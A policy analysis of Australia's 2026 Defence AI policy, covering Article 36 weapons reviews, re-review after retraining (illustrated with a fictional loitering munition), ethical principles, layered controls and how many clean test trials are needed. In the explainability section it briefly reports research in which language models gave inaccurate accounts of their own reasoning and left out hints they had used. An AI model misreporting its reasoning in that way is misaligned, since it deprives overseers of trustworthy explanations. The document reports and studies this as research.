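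Approval does not oblige Defence to buy or use the weapon. In their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja write that a finding that a weapon is unlawful should override any advice in its favour, but that decision-makers may still reject a lawful weapon on other grounds. The Accountable Officer would still have to decide whether the weapon's remaining risks are acceptable.

### How many states review their weapons

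More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I and have therefore promised to review new weapons. Some press comment on the policy wrongly held that few states have made this commitment, but few are known to carry it out. Buchan cites an estimate from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, conduct them as a matter of policy. In the Asia-Pacific, Australia and New Zealand are known to review weapons, according to an adviser quoted in *New technologies and implications for states* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict.

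The estimate is old, and it may be too low because states usually keep their reviews secret. Even if the true number were twice as high, most parties to the protocol would still not be known to carry out the reviews they promised.

Australia committed to legal reviews of weapons long before 2026. It submitted a paper called "The Australian Article 36 Review Process" to a UN expert group in 2018, according to a listing by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) also records the commitment. Australia has been unusually open about its review method. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that, until recently, no state had publicly disclosed how it reviews autonomous weapons.

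Australia has also tried to get other states to compare methods. In March 2023, it held a first expert meeting in Sydney on the legal review of autonomous weapons. Some participants wanted a weapon's users and their legal advisers to know what conditions the reviewers had assumed, so that they could tell whether a new situation needed another review or just ordinary legal advice on an operation.

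In April 2024, Copeland chaired a second meeting in Sydney, attended by government and outside experts from eight states. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that they discussed the role of industry, the security of autonomous weapons, and how much states should disclose. The states were Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, all Western countries or close partners of the West. The meeting could improve practice among them but do little to reassure Australia about Chinese or Russian weapons.

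Australia convened a third meeting in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Several of the experts from these meetings, including Copeland, Goussac and Liivoja, drew up a list of good practices. In a 2025 preview of the list, Goussac and Liivoja advised states to make legal reviews part of their wider design and purchasing decisions, avoid narrow arguments over whether a system technically needs a review, and plan time for reviews when they speed up procurement. Copeland has since written *The Role of Article 36 Legal Reviews Across the Military AI Assurance Lifecycle* (2026) for the special issue of the Australian Army Journal that Assaad and colleagues edited.

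### Does a system that only recommends targets need a review?

A missile that picks its own targets is plainly a weapon. A decision-support system doesn't destroy anything itself, so it needs a review only if it is a "means or method of warfare". Buchan uses a common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that uses it.

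Buchan applies this definition to two systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as military targets. Although human analysts check the suggestions and officers make the final decisions, Buchan classes both systems as means of warfare because they help the armed forces find what to attack. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count as a means of warfare.

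The United States takes a narrower approach, reviewing weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. Under that approach, software needs a review if it is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it runs continuously from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A separate program that sends suggestions to a human analyst could fall outside such a review.

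This matters to Australia because it buys a lot of American equipment. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006), the ICRC's standard guide, holds that a buyer must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on one by the seller or another state. For an American targeting program, there might be no earlier review for Australian lawyers to consult.

Goussac and Liivoja recommend focusing less on the label and asking whether international law regulates any of a system's functions. If a program helps to select targets, the law of targeting applies to that selection, and a state should check that its forces can use the program lawfully. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) likewise argues that reviews of AI used in targeting must apply targeting law. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* goes further and calls for legal safeguards throughout the life of a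 decision-support system, with Article 36 reviews as only one of them.

The main objection is the workload, because almost any intelligence database might eventually contribute to a strike, and Defence's lawyers cannot review them all in depth. But they could do a short review of a database that analysts search by hand and a full review of a program that ranks people for attack. That would be better than exempting every system in which a human makes the final decision, because an analyst who has a minute to check a suggestion may add little.

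In the policy, Defence does not take a position on whether AI decision support counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Australia's position on cyber operations may indicate an answer. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, Australia accepts that a cyber capability could "in certain circumstances" be a weapon, means or method of warfare, depending on how the armed forces use the software. The same test would be sensible for decision support.

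General-purpose models are the most likely to go without legal review. Buchan writes that a state studying software for law enforcement must review it as soon as the state determines that the software has a military application. Suppose Defence buys a frontier model to summarise documents, and two years later an intelligence unit starts using it to rank possible targets. By the same reasoning, the new use should prompt a review. But nobody has put AI into a weapon system, so the policy's rule on early advice might not prompt anyone to consult a lawyer.

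### Reviewing a system whose behaviour is hard to predict

Reviewers have to predict what a weapon will do in normal use. For an artillery shell, they can rely on measurements of its accuracy and blast. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that established test methods are hard to apply to many AI systems, which can be opaque, fail in conditions unlike their training data, or be vulnerable to enemy tampering.

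Buchan gives examples of how this could mislead a reviewer. A system might be excellent at telling soldiers from civilians in tests, but if nobody can explain why, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". A system that keeps learning after delivery may start behaving in ways nobody tested. An enemy could alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

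Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may limit the system to defensive use or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the armed forces cannot use it. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* relies more on verification and validation, the technical process of checking that a system meets its specification and does its intended job.

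Buchan probably asks too much if "explainable" means that engineers must account for each output of a neural network. Reviewers have long accepted weapons based on test statistics, and a large, varied set of trials can be good evidence even when the system's inner workings are obscure. But trials are evidence only about conditions like those tested. A limit such as "daylight only" works if reviewers know that darkness makes the system fail. If the actual cause is dust on the lens, the system can still fail in daylight, when reviewers expect it to work.

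The companies that build these systems also hold much of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja note that trade secrets, fear of liability and security classification can keep it from the reviewers, who may not have the expertise to interpret it. Contract terms that give an Accountable Officer access to test results would help the lawyers too.

Even a perfect review cannot settle how much human involvement the law ought to require or which uses of AI states should ban, because a review applies existing law. This is one reason Goussac and Liivoja call reviews "essential but insufficient".

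### When an update needs a new review

Developers can retrain an AI model many times after the lawyers have approved it. Article 36 covers "new" weapons, which raises the question of how much an old weapon has to change before it counts as new. The policy allows for reviews "as required throughout the technology life cycle" but does not specify what would require one.

States differ on which changes to a weapon require a further review. The United Kingdom's published policy, as quoted by Buchan, requires one after any change in a system's use or capability. Belgium reviews a weapon again if a modification alters its function, according to an officer who spoke at an event reported by the ICRC. Australia's 2020 instruction referred to material modification. The campaign group Article 36 has suggested that new evidence of harm should also lead to a further review.

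Buchan argues that the treaty requires a new review only after a material change. For example, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if it gains the ability to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel does not. Buchan therefore rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review, and cites the Australian guide as an example of it. The guide's review of autonomous weapons runs from their inception through their use in service.

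In this longer process, as Copeland describes it in a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, lawyers first inform the designers of the state's legal obligations. They then determine whether the weapon is lawful before it is used in armed conflict, and afterwards monitor whether it stays lawful in service. Monitoring takes less work than a full review each week, and Australia can choose to do it even if Buchan is right that the treaty does not require it.

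Goussac and Liivoja find a legal basis for later checks in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Unlike Article 36, this duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before their use. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires reviews, but only before a weapon reaches the battlefield and only against humanitarian law. Goussac and Liivoja have the better argument about updates, because a state that knows its weapon has changed and does not check the effects is hardly ensuring respect for the law.

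Materiality is a reasonable legal test, but it is difficult to apply to a retrained model. Buchan's examples involve changes that anyone can see from a description, whereas a retrained model may have the same function, hardware and name yet make different mistakes. Testers therefore have to test every update to find out whether the change is material, even though a minor one does not need a new legal review.

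Buchan points out that a change in the law can also require a new review. If Australia joined a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, its lawyers would have to review again the weapons they had already approved, even if the software had not changed.

### A loitering munition with a new model

Suppose the Army buys a loitering munition called Quoll, which attacks armoured vehicles without requiring its operator's approval. Quoll and its test results are fictional, and the policy does not prescribe the conditions described here.

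The project team consults Defence's lawyers while it is still writing the requirements, as the policy instructs. The lawyers ask for a way to call off an attack and for tests that include civilian vehicles. When the finished weapon arrives, they find that no treaty specifically prohibits it and that its warhead does not cause unnecessary suffering. They then consider Quoll's recognition model, which mistakes 1 in 200 civilian vehicles for armoured ones in open country by day and 1 in 20 among buildings.

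Quoll cannot judge whether an attack would be proportionate, so the commander must make that judgement before launching the attack. The judgement goes out of date as people move around. The lawyers approve Quoll for use in open country and daylight, for no more than 15 minutes at a time, and only where recent surveillance shows no civilian traffic. The operator must also be able to call off an attack until the last few seconds.

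Eight months later, the enemy starts mounting machine guns on pickup trucks. The company retrains the model to recognise them and offers the Army an update. In tests, the new version finds most of the armed pickups, but in open country it now mistakes 1 in 30 civilian vehicles for targets. Many of the misidentified vehicles are farmers' pickups carrying ladders or irrigation pipe.

The British wording would clearly require a review, since Quoll can now attack something it could not attack before. It is less clear that the Belgian wording would, because someone could argue that Quoll's function is still to find and destroy enemy vehicles. Buchan's test should lead to a new review, since the type of target and the risk to civilians have changed. Under the Australian policy, the Army is arguably adopting new AI in a weapon system, so it should at least ask the lawyers. But an official who sees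 the update as maintenance might not notice that the rule applies.

The Army should keep using the old model until the lawyers have finished reviewing the new version, because the approval was based on the old model's test results. The lawyers could then approve the new version only for areas with no civilian pickups, require an operator to confirm each pickup before an attack, or reject the update.

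If the company's next update only compresses the model to save battery power, and tests show the same error rates as before, the change would resemble Buchan's lighter drone, and a short note from the lawyers would be enough.

Defence could make these decisions easier by setting the triggers in the original approval. For Quoll, the lawyers could have stated that any version must return to them for review if it attacks a new type of target or misidentifies more than 1 in 200 civilian vehicles in the standard tests. This would build on the point from the first Sydney meeting that users need to know the conditions behind an approval. Such triggers would still miss some problems. For example, if the standard tests included no tractors, an updated version could be much worse at recognising them without exceeding the limit.

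### Proposals for faster reviews

If the company can retrain Quoll every two weeks but testing takes six weeks, the approved version will always be behind the latest one. In *Winning by the Rules* (September 2026), Wood and Hamilton argue that this mismatch is greatest for systems based on machine learning, because models benefit from retraining on current battlefield data and even small changes to that data can shift their behaviour. They also warn that if a review starts only when a weapon is ready for use, any fault found then may force the developer to redo every version built on the faulty one.

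Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to give advice when the company wants it, so that reviews would run alongside development. They wrote for the United States and other NATO members, and their main example is the senior-level policy review that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons, which is separate from its legal review. But the idea would also suit Australia's policy of raising legal questions early. Australian Defence Magazine reported that an Australian legal firm, Article 36 Legal, already has an initiative called Lawful by Design to help companies treat legal requirements as part of the design.

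Advisers who work beside a company's engineers for months may grow reluctant to find fault with the product. A company could also ignore advice it disliked, since the scheme is voluntary. Defence would have to keep the final review with lawyers who had not advised on the design, because the legal duty belongs to the state.

Advisers also cannot make the tests much shorter, and Wood and Hamilton accept that these systems will remain hard to test quickly even with less bureaucracy. In the Quoll example, a company lawyer might have seen at once that adding pickups meant adding a new type of target, and asked for more pictures of farmers' vehicles before the retraining began. That could have produced a better model and saved a round of tests. But the lawyer would still have needed test results to know how many farmers' pickups Quoll would mistake for targets.

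## Five principles for designing and using AI

The five principles apply both to weapons and to software that only orders spare parts. A weapon must satisfy them as well as pass its legal review. The Department of Defence calls the principles "values-based" and states each one in a single sentence. It gives no thresholds, worked examples or description of a breach, so project teams have to work those out themselves.

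### Accountable

Personnel must exercise "informed judgement and care" at every stage of a system's life cycle, and every outcome must be attributable to an identifiable Defence official. The rules on Accountable Officers cover much of this, but the duty of care applies to everyone who works on the system. A team could meet it by recording who made each important decision, what they knew and why they made it.

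An engineer who trained a model on pictures she had never looked at would breach the principle even if the model worked well. A project whose files named only a committee would also breach it, because a committee is not an official.

### Bias and harm mitigation

Designers must make it possible to detect, correct and mitigate "unintended bias and unintentional harm, where it can be reasonably anticipated". Bias here means errors that affect some people or things more than others. The team behind Magpie, the fictional tool that labels vehicles in drone video, would have to measure errors separately for each type of vehicle, because a low average error rate can hide a high rate for minibuses. The team would also need a way to retrain or restrict the tool, and someone to monitor its results in service.

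Bias can also affect Defence's own staff. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia’s Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, warn that algorithms could unfairly skew promotions, postings and honours against groups such as women. A team that built a promotion tool but threw away the data needed to compare results for men and women would breach the principle even if the tool was fair, because nobody could check. A tool with a known bias might comply if its designers had provided ways to find and reduce the bias, since the policy sets no maximum level of bias.

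The word "unintended" is there partly because military systems discriminate and cause harm on purpose. A recognition model should treat soldiers and civilians differently, and a weapon should harm its target. But designers may also foresee and accept harm they don't want. If they set Magpie to flag every doubtful truck as military so that analysts miss nothing, they know more civilians will come under suspicion. Defence should count that harm as unintended. Otherwise, a team could avoid the principle by documenting that it expected the side effect.

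"Reasonably anticipated" is harder to apply. Some limit is necessary, since no designer can guard against every conceivable accident, but the policy does not specify who must anticipate accidents or how hard they must look for them. After a cyclone, civilian relief trucks travel in convoys much as army trucks do, and Magpie might label them as military. Software engineers might never think of this, but a logistics officer with experience of disaster relief probably would. It would be better to judge a design team by what a competent team would have foreseen after asking people who know the conditions, which is close to the test courts use for negligence. Judging the team only by what it actually foresaw would excuse ignorance.

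Even that test misses harm that comes from several projects combined. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, ask about the "unintended but foreseeable" effects of acquiring military technology faster and on a larger scale. If twenty tools each speed up one step of an attack, commanders may end up with too little time to think, even if each tool is safe on its own.

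The policy's other provisions fill part of this gap. Defence must match its controls to "likely and potential consequences, including unintended outcomes", which covers more than designers can reasonably anticipate. It must also review incidents, and once a review has recorded a harm, the next team can hardly claim that the same kind of harm was unforeseeable.

### Explainable

The "function and relationship between inputs and outputs" of an AI system must be traceable, and the system must "meaningfully accommodate human-machine interactions". Ordinary software is fairly easy to trace. If a program rejects an order for a spare part, an engineer can find the line of code responsible. A large neural network has no such line because it turns inputs into outputs through millions or billions of numbers set during training, few of which mean anything to a person reading them.

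Tracing what happened is the easiest part. Defence can store each input, the model version, the output and the name of the person who acted on it, and engineers can usually rerun the calculation. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes a module for this in Allied IMPACT, a research system that lets one operator control many uncrewed vehicles. The module records how data changed and who or what changed it. Such records would show an investigator that Magpie labelled a bus as military, but not why it did so.

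Testers can learn something about the reasons for a model's output by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. If Magpie's label switches to "military" whenever a tarpaulin covers a truck's load, the tarpaulin evidently affects the label. Testers don't need to see inside the model to do this, but they learn only about the kinds of change they try.

Tracing how a network reached its answer is much harder. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this on one of Anthropic's language models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found the model added two numbers along parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and another working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about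 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Developers have since replaced these models and improved the methods, so the figures may not hold for a system that Defence buys now. But a staff officer who asks a model why it ranked one building above another still needs independent evidence that the answer is the real reason.

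"Traceable" plausibly requires at least complete records and tests of which inputs affect the output, with deeper analysis for dangerous uses. Defence can hardly have meant it to require a full account of how a network computes each output, since the policy covers frontier models. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) accepted in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that some AI decisions may remain opaque, as some human ones do, and left the required level of explanation to whoever certifies or buys the system. The 2026 policy does not set a level either.

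That omission affects accountability because the policy makes an official accountable in every case, however little explanation an AI system can provide. Gaetjens and colleagues asked how much explanation commanders need before it is fair to hold them accountable for acting on a system's recommendation.

More explanation does not always help. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that some explanations make people less sceptical and increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator controlling several vehicles can also have too much to read. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest designers sometimes choose a less efficient algorithm if it works more like human decision-making.

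Even a system simple enough to explain can also cause a disaster if nobody explains it. Devitt and colleagues cite the automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 Max. Operators and testing authorities did not know enough about the software, which contributed to crashes that killed hundreds of people.

A team would clearly breach the principle if it could not tell which version of a model produced an output. It would probably also breach the principle if it gave users recommendations that they could not question, correct or reject.

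### Human-centric

Teams must consider each AI technology's "planned, likely and potential impact on humans at all levels of involvement". In practice, a team would list everyone the system could affect, including its operators, the people it watches and those who live near a target, and revise the list when the system's use changes.

Allied IMPACT shows why operators belong on the list. Gaetjens and colleagues report that one person managed 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise, a job that would ordinarily take about 68 people. The team would have to consider how that workload affects the operator's judgement, as well as the danger to anyone in the vehicles' path.

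This is the weakest of the five principles. It covers even improbable harm, but only requires people to consider that harm. A team that identified a serious danger, wrote it down and changed nothing would still comply with the principle, although the law or the requirement for proportionate controls might stop the project.

### Reliable and secure

AI must perform reliably "against well-defined use cases", withstand change or interference, and have provisions for failure. A use case describes who will use a system, for what task and in which conditions. For Magpie, it could be labelling vehicles in daytime drone video for an analyst who checks every label. The team should add a maximum error rate so that testers can measure whether the tool meets it. The team should also try to fool the tool with altered images and make sure that analysts can work without it. Using Magpie at night without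 testing it in those conditions, or leaving a unit with no fallback, would be a breach.

Frontier models fit this principle badly because their developers build them for almost any task a user can describe. The same model can translate a letter, write software and draft a patrol plan, but doing one of these well doesn't guarantee that it will do the others well. Its answer may change with the wording of the request. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may replace the version that Defence tested. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps by itself, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

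Defence could approve one narrow use, such as summarising maintenance reports in English, and block the rest. That would satisfy the principle but waste most of the model's value. It could instead approve "help with written work", but that is too broad to test thoroughly, and calling it well-defined would make the principle nearly meaningless. A workable compromise would be a list of tested uses that grows as staff propose new ones. Low-risk drafting could start after a short trial, while any use that might get someone killed would wait for full testing.

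The principle could also apply if an intelligence unit started using a document-summarising model to rank targets. Ranking targets would plainly fall outside the tested use case, so an officer could object without first deciding whether the software was part of a weapon system.

Defining uses in advance has a drawback in fields that change quickly. The Strategist reported that in February 2026 the US Army dropped detailed specifications for electronic warfare and invited companies to propose solutions to broad problems. It argues that Australia is moving in the opposite direction. But a broad problem can still be a well-defined use case if it states what success and failure look like. Defence could ask for a system that jams unfamiliar drones without disrupting its own radios, and leave the method to the company. It would be difficult to choose test signals that resemble ones nobody has encountered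 yet.

### What Defence changed from the national principles

Defence drew on *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), a set of eight voluntary principles for businesses and public bodies from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It kept some of their substance but left out much of it.

| National principle | What Defence kept or added | What Defence left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Consideration of effects on people | Benefit to society and the environment |
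| Human-centred values | Human rights law, under the lawfulness requirement | Respect for diversity and individual autonomy |
| Fairness | Ways to detect and correct unintended bias | Inclusion and accessibility |
| Privacy protection and security | Resilience to interference | Privacy |
| Reliability and safety | Reliable performance, now against well-defined use cases | Little of substance |
| Transparency and explainability | Traceable inputs and outputs | Telling people when AI significantly affects them |
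| Contestability | Nothing | A timely way to challenge a system's use or outcome |
| Accountability | An identifiable official for each system | External review of systems that significantly affect a person's rights |

The national principles describe what AI systems "should" do, while most of Defence's use "must". Some of Defence's omissions also make sense in combat, since an army cannot tell enemy soldiers that AI has found them or let them appeal.

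But the policy also covers recruitment, promotion and other office work, where those reasons do not apply. Devitt and colleagues report that people at a 2019 Defence workshop worried that software could combine anonymous staff surveys with demographic data to identify who had made a negative comment. Privacy law still applies to the extent that it binds Defence, and the human-centric principle would require a team to consider the effect on staff, but neither gives an officer a way to challenge a promotion tool's assessment.

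The five principles omit contestability, though it might have suited the ADF. Devitt and Copeland quote the analyst Zoe Stanley-Lockman, who argued in 2021 that respectful disagreement with authority is already part of Australian military culture. She added that allies would need to know whether anyone could formally contest joint projects. Defence could have kept the principle for decisions about its own staff and exempted operations.

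### The 2021 method and its tools

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* came out of that workshop, which brought 104 people from 45 organisations to Canberra in 2019. Participants posted hypotheses on an online platform and rated one another's evidence. They noted that existing sets of AI principles could contradict each other and needed a clear method behind them, so Devitt and colleagues chose not to write another set. They organised 20 topics under five headings instead:

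- Responsibility: who answers for the AI
- Governance: how people control it
- Trust: what makes it trustworthy
- Law: how to use it lawfully
- Traceability: how to record what it does

They also proposed three tools. A project team uses a checklist to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how people will work with it and how the design prevents misuse. The team must also name its ethical framework, bring in experts and choose suitable tests. A risk matrix lists, for each project activity, the ethical issue, the risk of ignoring it, the planned action, a timeline and the person responsible.

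The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is a plan the contractor writes for projects whose ethical risk exceeds "a certain threshold". In the draft template, the contractor has to identify its legal and ethical experts, set the design milestones for legal and ethical tests, and explain how it will supervise subcontractors. Defence would use the plan to follow progress and prepare for Article 36 reviews.

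The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the method as workshop findings that might support future policy, and the template for the contractor's plan is marked as not officially approved. According to Devitt and Copeland, the government never formally adopted the method, though some developers used it. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in an article also called *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe the method's role in building Athena AI, an autonomous system from an industry-led project with government funding.

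Gaetjens and colleagues were the first to formally apply the method, using an imagined command system based on Allied IMPACT. They found it comprehensive but asked for a glossary, a guidebook with worked examples and a way to pick out the topics that matter for a given system. They used only parts of the checklist, so their study did not test the risk matrix or the contractor's plan. Devitt, the method's lead author, also co-wrote both case studies, and Bornstein worked for Athena AI. The case studies show that teams could use the method, but they are weak evidence that it made systems safer.

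The 2026 policy adopts none of the method's tools. The two documents share several ideas, including traceability, human control and a named person for each risk, but these are common in AI ethics and do not prove that the policy borrowed from the method. Gaetjens and colleagues had urged Defence to create an accountability framework, which the rules on Accountable Officers partly provide. Britain published its own principles in 2022 and added a more detailed directive in 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

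The contractor's plan would have been especially useful because the 2026 policy places no duties on companies. If the contract had included such a plan, Magpie's supplier would have had to describe its testing program before retraining the model, and the Army could have asked why the tests included no video shot at dusk.

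## Risk controls and testing

The third requirement, proportionate controls, governs how much a project team must check an AI system before anyone relies on it. The Department of Defence ties its controls to both likely and potential consequences, so a team must consider what will probably happen when people use the system and how bad the results could be.

A mistake by a chatbot that answers staff questions about leave would usually waste somebody's morning on the phone. But if an administrator connected the chatbot to personnel files, it could also reveal which unit was about to deploy. The word "potential" covers that risk even though it is unlikely, and the team could deal with it by keeping those files away from the chatbot. With software that recognises targets for a weapon, even an ordinary mistake could kill civilians or leave soldiers undefended.

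### Layers of control

Defence describes its controls as layers of policies, processes, training and procedures. They include test and evaluation, meaning trials that measure whether a system performs as required and the judgement drawn from them. They also include reviews after incidents, reporting and oversight. The policy does not match particular controls to particular systems, but for the chatbot and the targeting software a sensible set might look like this:

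| Layer | Leave chatbot | Target-recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | No access to personnel or classified files | Limits on terrain, weather and types of target |
| Training | A page of advice on checking answers | A course with practice at spotting wrong labels |
| Procedures | A link to a human adviser | A way to call off an attack and a fallback if the software fails |
| Test and evaluation | A few hundred questions checked against the leave rules | Thousands of trials, including attempts to deceive it |
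| Incident reviews | Correct the answer and find out who else received it | Suspend use, preserve the recordings and look for the cause |
| Reporting | A regular summary to the personnel branch | Prompt reports to the commander and the Accountable Officer |

Layered controls help because one can catch what another misses. If testers overlook a fault that appears only in fog, a trained operator may notice that the system's labels no longer make sense, and reviewers can warn the next unit. But the controls can also share a weakness. If trials understate the error rate in fog, operator training and the limits on use will probably repeat the mistake.

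Defence also requires a clear "chain of custody" for AI, presumably a record of who has held each system and what they did to it. Testers need this record because each test result applies to a particular version of a model. If a unit runs an unrecorded version, its commander may learn very little from the trials. The requirement applies only "within Defence", so it does not cover what a supplier did to the model before delivery.

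The policy does not define an incident, which makes incident reviews hard to organise. If Defence counts only actual harm, nobody has to review a near miss, such as when an analyst spots a wrong label and stops a strike in time. Yet that near miss reveals the same fault as a strike on the wrong vehicle would have. Near misses are also likely to be far more common than harmful incidents, which makes them the best source of data on how a system fails in service.

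### What each project has to decide for itself

The policy has no risk tiers, so it does not classify a chatbot as low risk or targeting software as high risk. It sets no maximum error rate and lists no required tests. Two teams could buy similar recognition software, one could test it for a week and the other for a year, and both could maintain that their controls were proportionate. A reviewer might think a week was far too short, but the policy contains no figure to cite.

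Other models were available. Opinio Juris' *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024) proposed a five-tier risk hierarchy for military AI, centred on testing, and Britain has a more detailed directive. With tiers, teams may describe a system so that it falls just below a threshold, and a category fixed in advance can be wrong for a new use. Still, Defence could set a minimum amount of testing for each tier and let officials ask for more. That would make it harder for teams to skimp on testing and would assure makers of low-risk systems that they won't face tests meant for missiles.

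The policy also doesn't give anyone express authority to take a system out of service. A base commander can order her own staff to switch off a faulty program, but not the staff of other bases that use it. The policy doesn't require Defence to suspend a system while it reviews an incident. The Accountable Officer is the natural choice to hold the power to withdraw a system, though there should be an exception for a unit under attack whose only alternative is worse than the flawed system.

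Defence plans to meet the policy by adjusting its existing governance or creating new mechanisms, which could fill these gaps. The policy lists the government's 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard as a related document. The standard recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards, but it is general guidance and includes no specific test for weapons.

Assaad and colleagues edited a special issue of the Australian Army Journal on military AI, and they want assurance built into AI from research to use. The issue includes Rain Liivoja's *Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and Manoj Harjani's *TEVV and the Responsible and Lawful Use of Military AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation".

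### Why military AI is hard to test

Defence has no wartime equivalent of the millions of kilometres of ordinary driving that a car software company can record. Operations are rare, each one is different, and secrecy limits who can use the recordings. Strikes can produce poor data because often nobody can return to the site to check what the target was. Simulators can supply more trials, but they reproduce only what their programmers thought to include.

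An enemy also has a strong incentive to make the software fail. Its crews can repaint vehicles, build decoys or park beside a school, and they will repeat whatever works. A failure rate measured before a war may therefore become inaccurate soon after the fighting starts.

A model trained on desert roads may also end up on a forested island, operated by reservists instead of the specialists who took part in the trials. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that testers should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and a particular user, since it makes little sense to call it reliable in general. This fits the policy's requirement for well-defined use cases but adds the user, whom a technical specification can easily leave out.

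AI systems may behave differently together than they do alone. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that competing AI systems could set off a cycle of attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to control. Testing a single system would not reveal this risk. The problem also arises on a smaller scale among friendly systems. In *Embracing autonomy in the land domain*, Ferguson (2026) asks how buyers can validate the many autonomous systems on the market and then make them work together.

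Commanders also want frequent updates. West, Keene and colleagues argue in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* that the side that adapts more quickly has the advantage in war. If they are right, the Army will often want to replace the model that testers have studied most thoroughly.

Perry World House finds that existing engineering practices work well for conventional weapons but need some changes for AI, especially in testing. More worryingly, it observes that armed forces are getting decision-support systems that developers built outside those practices. A missile project has test ranges, milestones and safety engineers from the start, whereas a headquarters may acquire a targeting program much as it would office software.

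*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls for rigorous review before deployment, but acknowledges that states may be less willing to do it if they think a rival's weapons are making them less secure. Skipping tests to field a system earlier is of little use if nobody trusts the system. *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* points out that a commander won't use an AI system without confidence that it will help the mission.

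### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose Defence buys software that warns a base of approaching drones, and wants to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Testers fly drones towards the base n times, and the software detects every one. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the failure rate is zero, because software that occasionally misses a drone can still detect all n by chance.

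If the software misses a fraction p of all drones, and the trials are independent, the probability of n detections in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

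Any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 30 clean trials, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10. After 300, the bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials (2,995 by the exact formula), or 75 days at 40 flights a day.

One missed drone raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 4,700. The testers must also count every failure. If they fix the fault and leave the missed drone out of the total, the bound is no longer valid.

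The trials have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Testers might have 3,000 video clips, 100 from each of 30 flights. If all the clips from one flight share the same weather, drone and camera angle, the system may succeed or fail on all of them together. In the worst case there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often people use the software and how much harm a failure does. At that rate, a base that faces five drones a month would expect to miss one about every 17 years, while a program that labels 10,000 vehicles a day would make about ten mistakes daily. Ten small mistakes in 10,000 answers would be excellent for a chatbot that answers questions about leave, but the same rate could be disastrous for targeting software unless people caught nearly all the mistakes.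 Under proportionate controls, officials should choose the acceptable rate first and then work out the number of trials, because otherwise the budget for test flights will determine how safe the system has to be.

### New conditions and new versions

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the drone-warning software misses 1 in 10,000 drones in dry weather but 1 in 50 in heavy rain, and the testers fly only on dry days. They have about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 flights without a miss. If they did, they would correctly report that the failure rate in dry weather was very probably below 1 in 1,000.

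The software goes to a base where a quarter of the drones arrive in heavy rain. Its overall failure rate there is about 1 in 200, five times the limit that the testers thought they had established. If the enemy notices the weakness and attacks only in heavy rain, the failure rate rises to 1 in 50. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but their random sample included only dry days, so the limit did not apply to attacks in rain.

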